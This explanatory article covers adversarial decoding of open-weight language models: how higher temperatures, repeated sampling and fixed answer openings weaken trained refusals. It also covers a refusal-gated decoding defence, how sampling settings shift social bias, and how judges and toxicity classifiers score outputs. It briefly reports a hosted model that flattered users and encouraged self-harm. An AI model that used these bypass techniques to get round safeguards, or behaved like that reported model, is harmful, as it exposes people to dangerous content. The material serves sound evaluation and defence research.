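# Bias and harmful content in open-weight language models under adversarial decoding

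## What is adversarial decoding, and why does it concern open-weight models?

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next. A separate procedure, called decoding, uses those probabilities to produce an answer one token at a time. Adversarial decoding means choosing or altering that procedure so that a model produces text its developer trained it to withhold, such as abuse aimed at an ethnic group or instructions for a crime. It concerns open-weight models most directly because anyone can download their trained parameters, called weights, and run them with a decoding procedure of their choice.

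Most open-weight models are not fully open-source, although many people call them that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes models like Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, which have downloadable weights, from fully open ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code. This difference affects research into where harmful text comes from, because outsiders can search the training data only if someone has released it.

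### From pretraining to refusal

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs the model over a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each next token a little better. The text is called the pretraining corpus, and the resulting model is called the base model. Few developers describe this stage in full, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, for handling long documents.

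A base model continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions of the same sort, since both continuations occur on the web. Pretraining gives it no systematic tendency to decline harmful requests. Some base models, though, are trained on more than ordinary web text. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and worked reasoning in the middle stage of training, so their base model had already trained on examples of helpful answering before the next phase began.

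The next phase, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant, and includes safety training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests and avoid harmful text. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a common sequence. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with the answers they want. For OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, this data included two sets on safety and declining requests, with 50,000 and 10,983 examples. In direct preference optimization, developers supply a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt, and training makes the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that pass a fixed rule-based check, which suits mathematics and code better than questions of harm.

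In the preference stage of *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the model answers each harmful prompt three times under ordinary sampling and once more under an instruction to refuse. If it produces both a natural refusal and an unsafe answer, the two become a training pair in which the refusal is preferred. This works only because the same model, with the same weights, can refuse a request in one sample and comply with it in the next. A refusal is text drawn from the same probabilities as any other answer. Safety training makes refusals more likely, but no separate rule inside the model guarantees them.

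Safety training commonly acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, but some methods reach further. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) linked this shallow training to several ways of defeating refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a staged form of preference training pushed down the tokens of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form between positions 20 and 100.

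### From probabilities to text

At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into the next-token distribution. With uᵢ for the logit of token i and T for the temperature, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models that vocabulary holds 201,088 tokens. The decoder picks one, appends it to the text, and the model computes a fresh distribution for the next position. The probability of a complete answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it, and an unusual early token changes every later distribution.

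Dividing one token's probability by another's shows what temperature does:

pᵢ / pⱼ = exp((uᵢ − uⱼ) / T)

A temperature above 1 shrinks the gap between two logits and flattens the distribution, while a temperature below 1 does the opposite. The ranking of the tokens stays the same. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about rainbows that stops just before the word "light". At temperature 1, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%. At temperature 3, these become 34.4% and 8.1%, and most of the remaining probability is spread across many other words.

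Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so temperature has no effect on it. It works badly for long open-ended text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that decoding for maximum probability made even a good model of the time get stuck in repetitive loops, while sampling from the full distribution produced text that drifted into nonsense. They attributed the nonsense to the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together get drawn too often.

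The usual remedy is to cut off the unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens; *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used the top ten to write stories. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set grows when many continuations are plausible and shrinks when one dominates. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most probable token's. If that fraction is one tenth, the cut-off in the rainbow sentence at temperature 3 is 3.44%. Only "light" and "sunlight" meet it, and after rescaling "light" is back at 80.9%.

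Default temperatures usually lie between 0.6 and 1.0, according to La Rosa (2026) in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*. Truncation cut-offs let people use higher temperatures without the text becoming incoherent. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, point out that high temperatures have become practical for creative writing but also weaken refusals.

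### What the holder of the weights controls

Someone who uses a hosted model sends text to a company, which runs the model and sends text back. The company can filter requests and answers and watch for misuse. It also decides which settings users may change, and can later remove them. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026, a request can fail if it sets the temperature, top-p or top-k, or if it supplies the opening words of the model's answer. Anthropic rejects any non-default value for those three sampling settings on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but still accepts such settings on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Moonshot AI's *models overview* lists the temperature and top-p of its hosted Kimi K2.5 as fixed. Whatever the reasons for these limits, they remove the controls that adversarial decoding relies on.

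None of this restricts a person with a copy of the weights, who can read the full next-token distribution at every step, set any temperature, supply any opening and sample the same request as often as the hardware allows. Developers often release filters alongside open models, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call them trivial for such a user to disable, and nobody can centrally monitor how the model is used. The only safeguard left is then the refusal behavior trained into the weights.

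Developers also cannot recall a faulty open-weight model. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of the hosted GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned all users to the previous version. It cannot do this for its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned at launch that determined attackers could train away the models' refusals and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Advanced open-weight models are also only several months behind the best proprietary systems in capability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

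Adversarial decoding takes three broad forms. The first changes the sampling settings to raise the chance of drawing something other than the most likely answer, which for a harmful request is usually a refusal. The second fixes the start of the answer, so that the model continues from words it would probably not have produced. The third uses another model to shift the token probabilities towards answers that the safety-trained model alone would rank low.

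Adversarial decoding leaves the weights as the developer released them, unlike fine-tuning, in which a user trains the model further. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Adversarial decoding also differs from adversarial prompting, which works through the wording of the request and can succeed against hosted models too. When only the sampling settings change, the safety-trained model already gave some probability to any text that appears. When a second model helps choose the tokens, some of the content may come from that model, so the output is weaker evidence about what the safety-trained model learned.

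The same access also helps outside evaluators, who can test an open-weight model under conditions its developer did not choose and repeat one another's measurements on an identical copy. With a hosted model, they are limited to the settings the company allows, which can change.

### A worked example

Suppose that a harmful request leaves the model with just two possible openings, one that refuses and one that complies, and that the refusing one has a logit higher by 3. Greedy decoding picks the refusal every time. Under sampling, the softmax formula for two options reduces to

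q = 1 / (1 + exp(3 / T))

where q is the chance of complying. At temperature 1, exp(3) is about 20.1, so q is 1/21.1, or 4.7%, and the model refuses 95.3% of the time. At temperature 2, exp(1.5) is about 4.48, so q rises to 18.2% and refusals fall to 81.8%.

Someone who wants a harmful answer can ask again. If each sample complies with chance q, independently of the others, then ten samples in a row all refuse with chance (1 − q)¹⁰, and the chance of at least one non-refusal is

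1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

This gives 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or about 38%, at temperature 1 and about 87% at temperature 2. The table also includes temperature 0.6, the default La Rosa found in the settings file of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Decoding | Chance of refusing, one sample | Chance of complying, one sample | At least one non-refusal in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.6 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 6.5% |
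| Sampling, temperature 1 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 38% |
| Sampling, temperature 2 | 81.8% | 18.2% | 87% |

This model would appear perfectly safe in a test that used only one greedily decoded response per prompt. Much of the risk comes from repeated attempts. The chance of getting at least one non-refusal exceeds one half after 15 attempts at temperature 1 and after four at temperature 2.

Cutting off unlikely tokens changes the result abruptly. At temperature 1, the refusing opening has a probability of 95.3%, so min-p at one tenth sets the cut-off at 9.5%. This removes the complying opening, which has a probability of 4.7%, and the model refuses every time. At temperature 2, the cut-off is 8.2% and the complying opening remains available at 18.2%. A sampler meant only to keep text coherent can therefore protect refusals at one temperature but not at another.

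The arithmetic covers only two openings, but a real model has a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. A higher temperature moves probability towards all the unlikely ones, most of which belong to no sensible answer. Some models then produce garbled text, which is not a refusal but gives no help with a crime. La Rosa sampled thirteen open-weight models without any cut-off, and six of them lost 17 to 38 points of accuracy on a general knowledge test between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3, because their output ran on until it hit the length limit or never reached an answer.

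The opening of a response also does not determine the rest. Each later token is sampled too, so a model may begin to comply and then back out, or apologise first and then give part of the information. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, had to include a category for partial answers between refusal and compliance. Even greedy decoding is not perfectly repeatable on real hardware, because rounding in the processor's arithmetic can change which token is chosen when the top candidates are close. The judge models that label the answers also make errors.

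The formula applies to a single request, and q varies between requests. Suppose a model never grants nine out of ten requests and grants the tenth half the time. The average q is 5%, and the formula would then predict a non-refusal within ten samples for 40% of requests. The true figure is 10%, because the model refuses the other nine every time. When q varies, using its average always overstates the share of requests that the model will grant at least once, and the overstatement grows with the spread in q. The toy figure of 87% is therefore not a forecast. In the experiments of Howard and colleagues at temperature 2, ten samples produced a coherent non-refusal for between 14.5% and 38.2% of the requests that each model had refused under greedy decoding.

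### Harmful content and social bias

Content can be harmful because of what it enables, as with a usable recipe for a poison, or what it expresses, as with a tirade against immigrants. A reader can judge either from the text alone. Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model describes, ranks or treats groups of people, and it shows only across many texts. It therefore makes sense to test for the two separately, as OpenAI did when it tested its gpt-oss models for "disallowed content" and "fairness and bias" under separate headings.

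Bias and harmful content can each occur without the other. A recipe for poison is harmful but mentions no social group. A thousand reference letters can show bias by praising men for leadership and women for diligence, even if every letter is courteous and none would seem objectionable by itself. An abusive passage about a religion is harmful in itself, and a model that writes such passages far more readily about one religion than another is also biased. Refusals can also show bias, for example if a model declines to write jokes about one nationality but writes them about a neighbouring one.

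Repeated sampling affects the assessment of harmful content and bias differently. A person seeking harmful instructions needs them only once, so the worst answer matters most, and the at-least-one formula gives the probability of getting such an answer. Bias is assessed from the overall pattern of answers, so more samples give a better estimate of it without making the model more biased.

Temperature may even push bias and harmful content in opposite directions. Suppose that a model is writing about an unnamed engineer and that the logit for "he" is 3 higher than the logit for "she". By the same arithmetic as in the refusal example, greedy decoding writes "he" every time, sampling at temperature 1 does so 95.3% of the time, and sampling at temperature 2 does so 81.8% of the time. The higher temperature, which lets more harmful answers through, weakens the stereotype, while greedy decoding,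 which looked safest on refusals, makes it strongest.

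## How much do sampling settings change refusals and bias?

Raising the temperature barely affects how safety-trained models answer most harmful requests, but makes their answers to a minority much less predictable, so repeated sampling produces harmful answers. The evidence on social bias is weaker and more mixed, and most measured effects in recent models are small.

### Refusals that change from one sample to the next

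Larsen put the same 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The requests came from two public test sets, AdvBench (491) and HarmBench (385), and contained no added wording meant to trick the models. Each model answered every request at temperatures of 0 (greedy decoding), 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, five times at each temperature with different random seeds. This gave 70,080 answers in all. Larsen switched off top-p and top-k, so no cut-off removed unlikely tokens.

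A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Larsen then summarised the 20 labels for each request p in a Safety Stability Index:

SSI(p) = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / N

Here each n is the number of answers with that label, and N is 20. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 compliant ones, so its index was 9/20, or 0.45. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agree. The index measures consistency, not safety, so a model that complied all 20 times would score 1.

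Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests changed label at least once.

| Model | Requests whose label changed in 20 answers | In five greedy answers | In five answers at temperature 1.0 | Share of all answers that refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 79.3% |
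| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 92.5% |

On average, the share of requests whose label changed among five answers rose from 7.8% under greedy decoding to 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Labels changed under greedy decoding partly because rounding in the processor can alter the answers. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical greedy answers to only 17.6% of the requests, compared with 73.4% for Llama. The judge also labelled some identical answers differently, which accounts for at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes under greedy decoding.

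Many flips were only between a refusal and a partial answer. The average share of requests that flipped falls from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals, and to 17.8% if they count as compliance. In 454 of the 3,504 model-request pairs (13%), at least one of the 20 answers complied fully. Compliance was not rare in most of these pairs, since the median rate was about half. The models gave inconsistent answers to a limited set of requests and consistently refused most of the others.

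### Which requests waver

Larsen also sorted the requests into 12 categories of harm. Requests to reproduce copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and requests about self-harm were the most stable.

| Category | Requests | Mean stability index | Unstable requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 0.568 | 89.3% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 0.822 | 20% |
| Hacking | 118 | 0.862 | 22% |
| Self-harm | 15 | 0.990 | 0% |

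Copyright requests also had the highest compliance rate, 45.9%. Larsen suggests that safety training gives models clear guidance on self-harm but less clear guidance on whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. Prompts with obviously alarming words such as "bomb" got slightly more stable answers, which fits that explanation, although the correlation was weak (0.18). A good part of the 18–28% instability therefore involves requests for song lyrics and book passages, so that figure is not a rate of dangerous lapses.

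These categories are rough. The data had no category labels, so Larsen assigned them afterwards by searching each request for keywords, and 292 requests matched none. Only 15 requests were labelled as self-harm. The percentages for copyright, misinformation and hacking imply about 132 unstable requests in total, but Larsen's highest overall figure for any model implies only about 125, so some requests may be in two categories. The gap between copyright and the other categories is too wide for such errors to explain, but they might change the order of the middle categories.

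### Why the least stable temperature had the lowest compliance

Across the four models, compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0% of answers, even though stability was worst there. Both can be true because stability depends on whether the labels for each request agree, while the compliance rate is an average over all answers. Suppose a model answers ten requests five times each. Under greedy decoding, it grants one request every time and refuses the other nine, so it complies in 5 of 50 answers and no label changes. At a higher temperature, it grants that request twice and two others once each. It then complies in 4 of 50 answers, but three requests get a mix of compliant answers and refusals.

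This shows how the average can fall but doesn't explain why it did. Larsen tentatively suggests that some answers became too incoherent at temperature 1.0 to help with the request. That is plausible because the sampling settings didn't exclude unlikely tokens and the judge had no separate label for garbled text. The low figure is therefore poor evidence that a higher temperature makes a model safer.

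### Higher temperatures and more attempts

Howard and colleagues sampled at temperatures up to 2.0 and kept the text readable by excluding unlikely tokens. They tested seven open-weight models on 2,650 prompts: 1,300 that should be refused and 1,350 harmless ones, including some that sound dangerous. For each model, they found the prompts it refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten new answers to each. Three judge models voted on whether an answer was a refusal, and a separate test screened out incoherent text.

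When sampled once at temperature 2.0, models still refused an average of 91.9% of the prompts they had refused under greedy decoding. The results look worse over ten samples, and the table gives the share of these prompts that drew at least one coherent non-refusal.

| Model | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
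| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |

Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 2.0 multiplied the share by about 1.5 for Qwen2.5 and by almost 5 for Llama. The ranking does not isolate the effect of the models' safety training, because their cut-off rules also differed. Llama needed a special rule because 99.97% of its answers at temperature 2.0 were garbled with its default top-p setting.

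A non-refusal is also not always harmful, since models sometimes refuse harmless prompts. This matters little for Qwen2.5, because about 92% of the prompts it refused were ones it should refuse. On those prompts, 4.3% of single samples were coherent non-refusals at temperature 1.0 and 6.2% at temperature 2.0. If every prompt had the same 6.2% chance of a non-refusal per sample, ten samples would produce at least one for about 47% of prompts. The measured share was 25.1%, including the few harmless prompts, so the risk is concentrated in a minority of prompts, as in Larsen's data.

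Counting only the prompts a model refused under greedy decoding also makes the loss of refusals look larger than the change in the overall refusal rate, because sampling can turn compliance into refusal too. Howard and colleagues drew most of their prompts from the WildJailbreak collection. On its harmful prompts, refusals fell by between 1.2 and 9.6 percentage points from greedy decoding to temperature 2.0. Qwen3.8 had the largest fall, but part of it came from garbled text, which made up to 7.2% of that model's output.

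Temperature changes the wording of refusals too. Among Qwen2.5's refusals of harmful prompts, the share with a standard opening, such as an apology followed by "I can't", fell from 75.8% at temperature 1.0 to 51.1% at temperature 2.0. An evaluator who recognised refusals only by such phrases would greatly overestimate how much the higher temperature reduces refusals.

Howard and colleagues also cite earlier work in which changing only the sampling settings made safety-trained models from 2023 give far more harmful answers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, repeated one such experiment on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Meta's Llama 2. They drew 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings. The chance that a single answer was harmful stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share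 of requests with at least one harmful answer in 49 attempts rose with temperature.

The average hid differences between requests. At higher temperatures, success became less likely for many requests, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Suppose a model complies with one request 40% of the time and never with another. If a higher temperature changes these rates to 30% and 10%, the average is still 20%, but with 49 attempts at each request, the model is now almost certain to comply with both at least once. For the second request, the probability is 1 − 0.9⁴⁹, or 99.4%. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the earlier gains came from combining a more random setting with many attempts, not from the setting alone.

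With enough attempts, even an ordinary temperature exposes many failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test set. The model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them under greedy decoding, but to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 samples at temperature 1.0. Scoring errors also accumulate over that many attempts. A scorer that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would on average produce at least one false success for 63% of requests. Incoherent answers that contain words from the request and no refusal phrase, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes, are a likely source of such errors. The 74.0% figure is good evidence that rare failures exist, but its exact size depends heavily on the scorer.

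### Protecting refusals from the sampler

Howard and colleagues' defence, refusal-gated decoding, lets the greedy answer decide whether the model refuses. It works as follows:

1. The software starts a greedy answer and, after each token, compares the text with a list of openings that the model commonly uses to refuse.
2. If the text stops matching every opening on the list, the software discards it and samples a new answer to the original prompt at the chosen high temperature.
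3. If the text still matches when the greedy answer ends, the user receives that answer.

When the model is not going to refuse, the greedy text usually stops matching within a few tokens, so the check added only 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for such prompts. Generating a full greedy answer first would have nearly doubled that time.

At temperature 2.0, the defence raised the average share of greedy refusals that survived from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of refused prompts that produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%. Most of the remaining failures occurred when the greedy refusal had an opening that was not on the list. About a fifth of Qwen2.5's refusals had such openings, although the sampled answers that replaced them were usually refusals too.

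Because the method preserves the model's existing decisions, it offers no protection when the greedy answer already complies with a harmful request, and it also preserves mistaken refusals of harmless requests. With the method, the share of harmless prompts that models answered was 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points lower than with ordinary sampling.

This is a useful trade for a company that hosts an open-weight model, because customers can raise the temperature for fiction or brainstorming while the company keeps running the check on its own servers. But like the filters that developers release alongside open models, the check is not part of the weights, so anyone who runs their own copy can leave it out.

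Protection trained into a model's weights may still weaken as sampling becomes more random. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Its method, PreSafe, trains a model to decide whether to refuse before it starts reasoning. On 250 WildJailbreak prompts at temperature 0.6, PreSafe cut the attack success rate of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 64.4% to 18.8%.

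In an appendix, Chen and colleagues varied the sampling settings for two models trained this way. Attack success generally rose with temperature, top-p and top-k. Temperature had the strongest effect, and attack success on WildJailbreak rose sharply at temperatures above 0.8. Larsen instead found that compliance dropped at temperature 1.0, but the studies used different models, requests and judges. Chen and colleagues show the trend in a chart without listing the rates, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

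Switching off written reasoning had a much larger effect on models without PreSafe training. For the same DeepSeek model, it cut attack success on StrongREJECT from 70.9% to 3.1%, though the model's score on a mathematics competition also fell from 50.0% to 19.3%. Safety tests therefore need to report other settings as well as temperature.

### Do the same settings change bias?

Researchers studied how sampling settings affect bias before safety-trained chat models were common. Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, tested GPT-2 and GPT-Neo 1.3B, two base models that had not been trained to refuse requests. They gave the models the beginnings of sentences about people of different genders, races, religions and sexual orientations, and generated 100 continuations of each at every setting of temperature, top-p and top-k.

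Dhamala and colleagues scored the continuations for sentiment, which is whether the wording is positive or negative overall, and for regard, which is whether the text presents the person or group as worthy of respect. The two can differ because a cheerful sentence can still be demeaning. For each group, they calculated the share of texts that scored as negative, and counted a model as unfair if that share was higher for some groups than for others.

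The main trade-off was that settings that produced more varied text also produced more negative text, with correlations above 0.83 for all three sampling methods. The gaps between groups shrank, but mostly because text about the group that had been described more favorably became more negative. Raising GPT-2's temperature increased the share of texts with negative regard from 15.6% to 28.1% for women and from 26.6% to 32.9% for men, which narrowed the gap from 11.0 points to 4.8. GPT-Neo showed the same pattern for Christians and atheists. As top-p increased, negative regard rose from 14.2% to 34.9% for Christians and from 37.6% to 45.5% for atheists.

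Sampling settings could also change which group a model favoured. GPT-2 wrote more favourably about Christians than Muslims on one side of a top-p of about 0.65, and the reverse on the other side. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model at different settings and reach opposite conclusions. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) independently gave a similar warning. In one comparison, GPT-2's toxicity rate for Sikhism was 18 times that for Hinduism with 10-token continuations, but only 3.8 times with 40-token ones. Greedy decoding gave disproportionately high ratios, as in the earlier "he" and "she" example, although that test used only one continuation per prompt.

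Newer models generally show smaller changes. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) tested whether programs written by language models treat groups differently. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1.0 lowered the bias score of standard models from 0.51 to 0.43 but also lowered code quality from 0.71 to 0.65. Reasoning models hardly changed. In *FAIRGAMER* (2025), which measures bias in the decisions of video game characters, the same temperature increase improved the fairness score of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 5% at most.

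In other tests, changing the sampling settings did not consistently raise or lower bias. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found no single temperature that minimised bias across its four models. *DIF* (2025), a test of implicit bias, found that changing the temperature made the scores considerably noisier but produced no clear pattern. *How far can bias go?* (2024) found that the OLMo base model's association of genders with occupations changed little with the decoding method, while the instruction-tuned versions varied more.

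The effect of sampling settings can also depend on which form of bias a test measures. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examined stereotypes from Nepali society. As top-p rose from 0.3 to 0.85 and above, average agreement with biased statements increased from 0.364 to 0.414, but bias in sentences the model completed stayed about the same. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) studied how OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chooses pronouns. A higher temperature weakened the link between pronoun choice and cultural stereotypes when there was no earlier pronoun to influence the choice, but it had no systematic effect when the model had relevant context.

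The tests of code, game characters and Nepali stereotypes all stopped at temperature 1.0, so they do not show what happens to bias under the more extreme settings that weaken refusals most. At 2.0, a safety-trained model might also answer some prompts about social groups that it would otherwise refuse, which could change its measured bias even if its underlying associations stayed the same.

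## How are harmful and biased outputs measured?

Researchers cannot read all the text that sampling experiments produce, so they use software to label most of it, and the choice of software can determine the result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested three open-weight models with a bypass that translates requests into less widely spoken languages. The bypass was scored as successful for 96.0% of requests when software searched for refusal phrases, but for only 2.7% when a judge model rated how specific and convincing the answers were.

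### Attack success rate

The usual headline figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. A tester draws up to K answers to each of n requests, and a request counts as a success if the scorer flags at least one of them:

ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for some t ≤ K]

Here qᵢ is a request, yᵢₜ is the t-th answer to it, and J is the scorer, which returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for anything else. The term 1[…] equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula counts requests, not answers, so a model that refuses each request 99 times and gives one harmful answer has an ASR of 100% when K is 100.

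An ASR therefore means little unless the tester also reports K and J. In one comparison on Vicuna-7B, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found an ASR of 64% for a method that repeatedly rewords requests and 32% for one that sets them in a fictional scene. When both methods were limited to five answers per request, the rewording method's ASR fell to 16%, while the fictional method's was 66%. The limit also cut the rewording method from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

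### Refusal phrases and word lists

The simplest scorer searches each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't" and counts every answer without one as harmful. It is fast and perfectly repeatable, but it also counts answers that neither refuse the request nor carry it out. With the translated requests, 31 of the 50 Vicuna answers selected for review only translated the request back into English. The scorer can also miss harmful answers, since a model may apologise and then comply.

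Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared phrase matching with human judgment. Five people rated 1,361 answers that four models had given under 17 bypass methods, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Phrase matching overstated the average rating by 0.48. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking of the methods had a rank correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so a tester who relied on it would have tended to rate less effective methods as more dangerous.

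Part of the reason is that methods that suppress refusals often damage the answers too. Souly and colleagues tried 37 methods on Dolphin, a model trained to comply with everything, so any drop in its scores had to come from worse answers rather than refusals. They also applied the methods to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the methods that best suppressed refusals in safety-trained models tended to lower answer quality. Those methods worked through prompts, but a high sampling temperature can also damage answers.

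A word list flags any answer that contains a slur or swearword, but it misses much toxic text. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) blocked GPT-2 from producing any word on a long list of offensive terms and sampled 25 continuations of each prompt. The share of harmless prompts that led to toxic text at least once fell only from 48% to 43%, so most of the toxicity that their classifier found did not depend on the listed words. Word lists also flag text that quotes a slur to condemn it.

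### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier is a model trained on human ratings to score how offensive a text is. The most widely used is the Perspective API, an online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It returns a score from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make people leave a discussion.

Gehman and colleagues built their test set, RealToxicityPrompts, from about 100,000 sentences found on the web. They cut each sentence in half, had a model continue the first half 25 times, and scored every continuation with Perspective. With s(yᵢⱼ) for the score of continuation j of prompt i, their two measures are

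expected maximum toxicity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ s(yᵢⱼ)

toxicity probability = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[maxⱼ s(yᵢⱼ) ≥ 0.5]

Expected maximum toxicity is the average of each prompt's highest toxicity score, and toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. If the highest score is 0.9 for one prompt and 0.3 for another, expected maximum toxicity is 0.6 and toxicity probability is 50%. For GPT-3, the two measures were 0.52 and 50% on non-toxic prompts, and 0.75 and 87% on toxic ones.

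Like ASR, both measures rise with the number of samples, as *Aya Model* (2024) points out, so results based on different numbers of continuations are not comparable. Gehman and colleagues sampled 10 continuations per prompt for one slow detoxification method and 25 for the others, which probably made the slow method look less toxic by comparison.

Toxicity classifiers measure tone, which is a poor guide to whether an answer helps with a crime, since a working recipe for a poison can read like a chemistry textbook. On a scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI's moderation service, which flags several kinds of harmful text, understated harm by 0.16 on average compared with the human ratings that Souly and colleagues collected. Its average error was 0.76 on answers that people had rated as at least partly harmful.

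Even on tone, Perspective is less reliable with machine-written text. Gehman and colleagues compared its ratings with their own judgments on 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs. Agreement was 88% for the documents and 80% for the outputs, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.65.

Some of Perspective API's errors also fall on particular groups. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. Jigsaw's early tests found that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic just for naming an identity. Later studies found that Perspective disproportionately flagged African American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs, while it missed implied hatred. In one test, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and its English equivalent scored 0.97. Outsiders can measure these gaps but can't explain them, because Jigsaw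 did not document who rated the training texts.

These errors can distort comparisons between language models. A model that writes respectfully about gay men may score as more toxic than one that never mentions them, and a model that answers in African American English may score worse than an equally polite model that does not.

Jigsaw will run the Perspective API until December 31, 2026, and offers no help with moving to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Results were already hard to reproduce because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study that rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a public benchmark.

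After Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to rerun the older tests on new outputs. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million existing texts, so researchers will still be able to compare new classifiers with Perspective. None of the replacements they examined is fully satisfactory. Detoxify, an open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so shares Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. It covers seven languages, while Perspective covers 18. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the service's name. Open-weight classifiers avoid that problem if researchers record which version they used.

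### Judge models and graded rubrics

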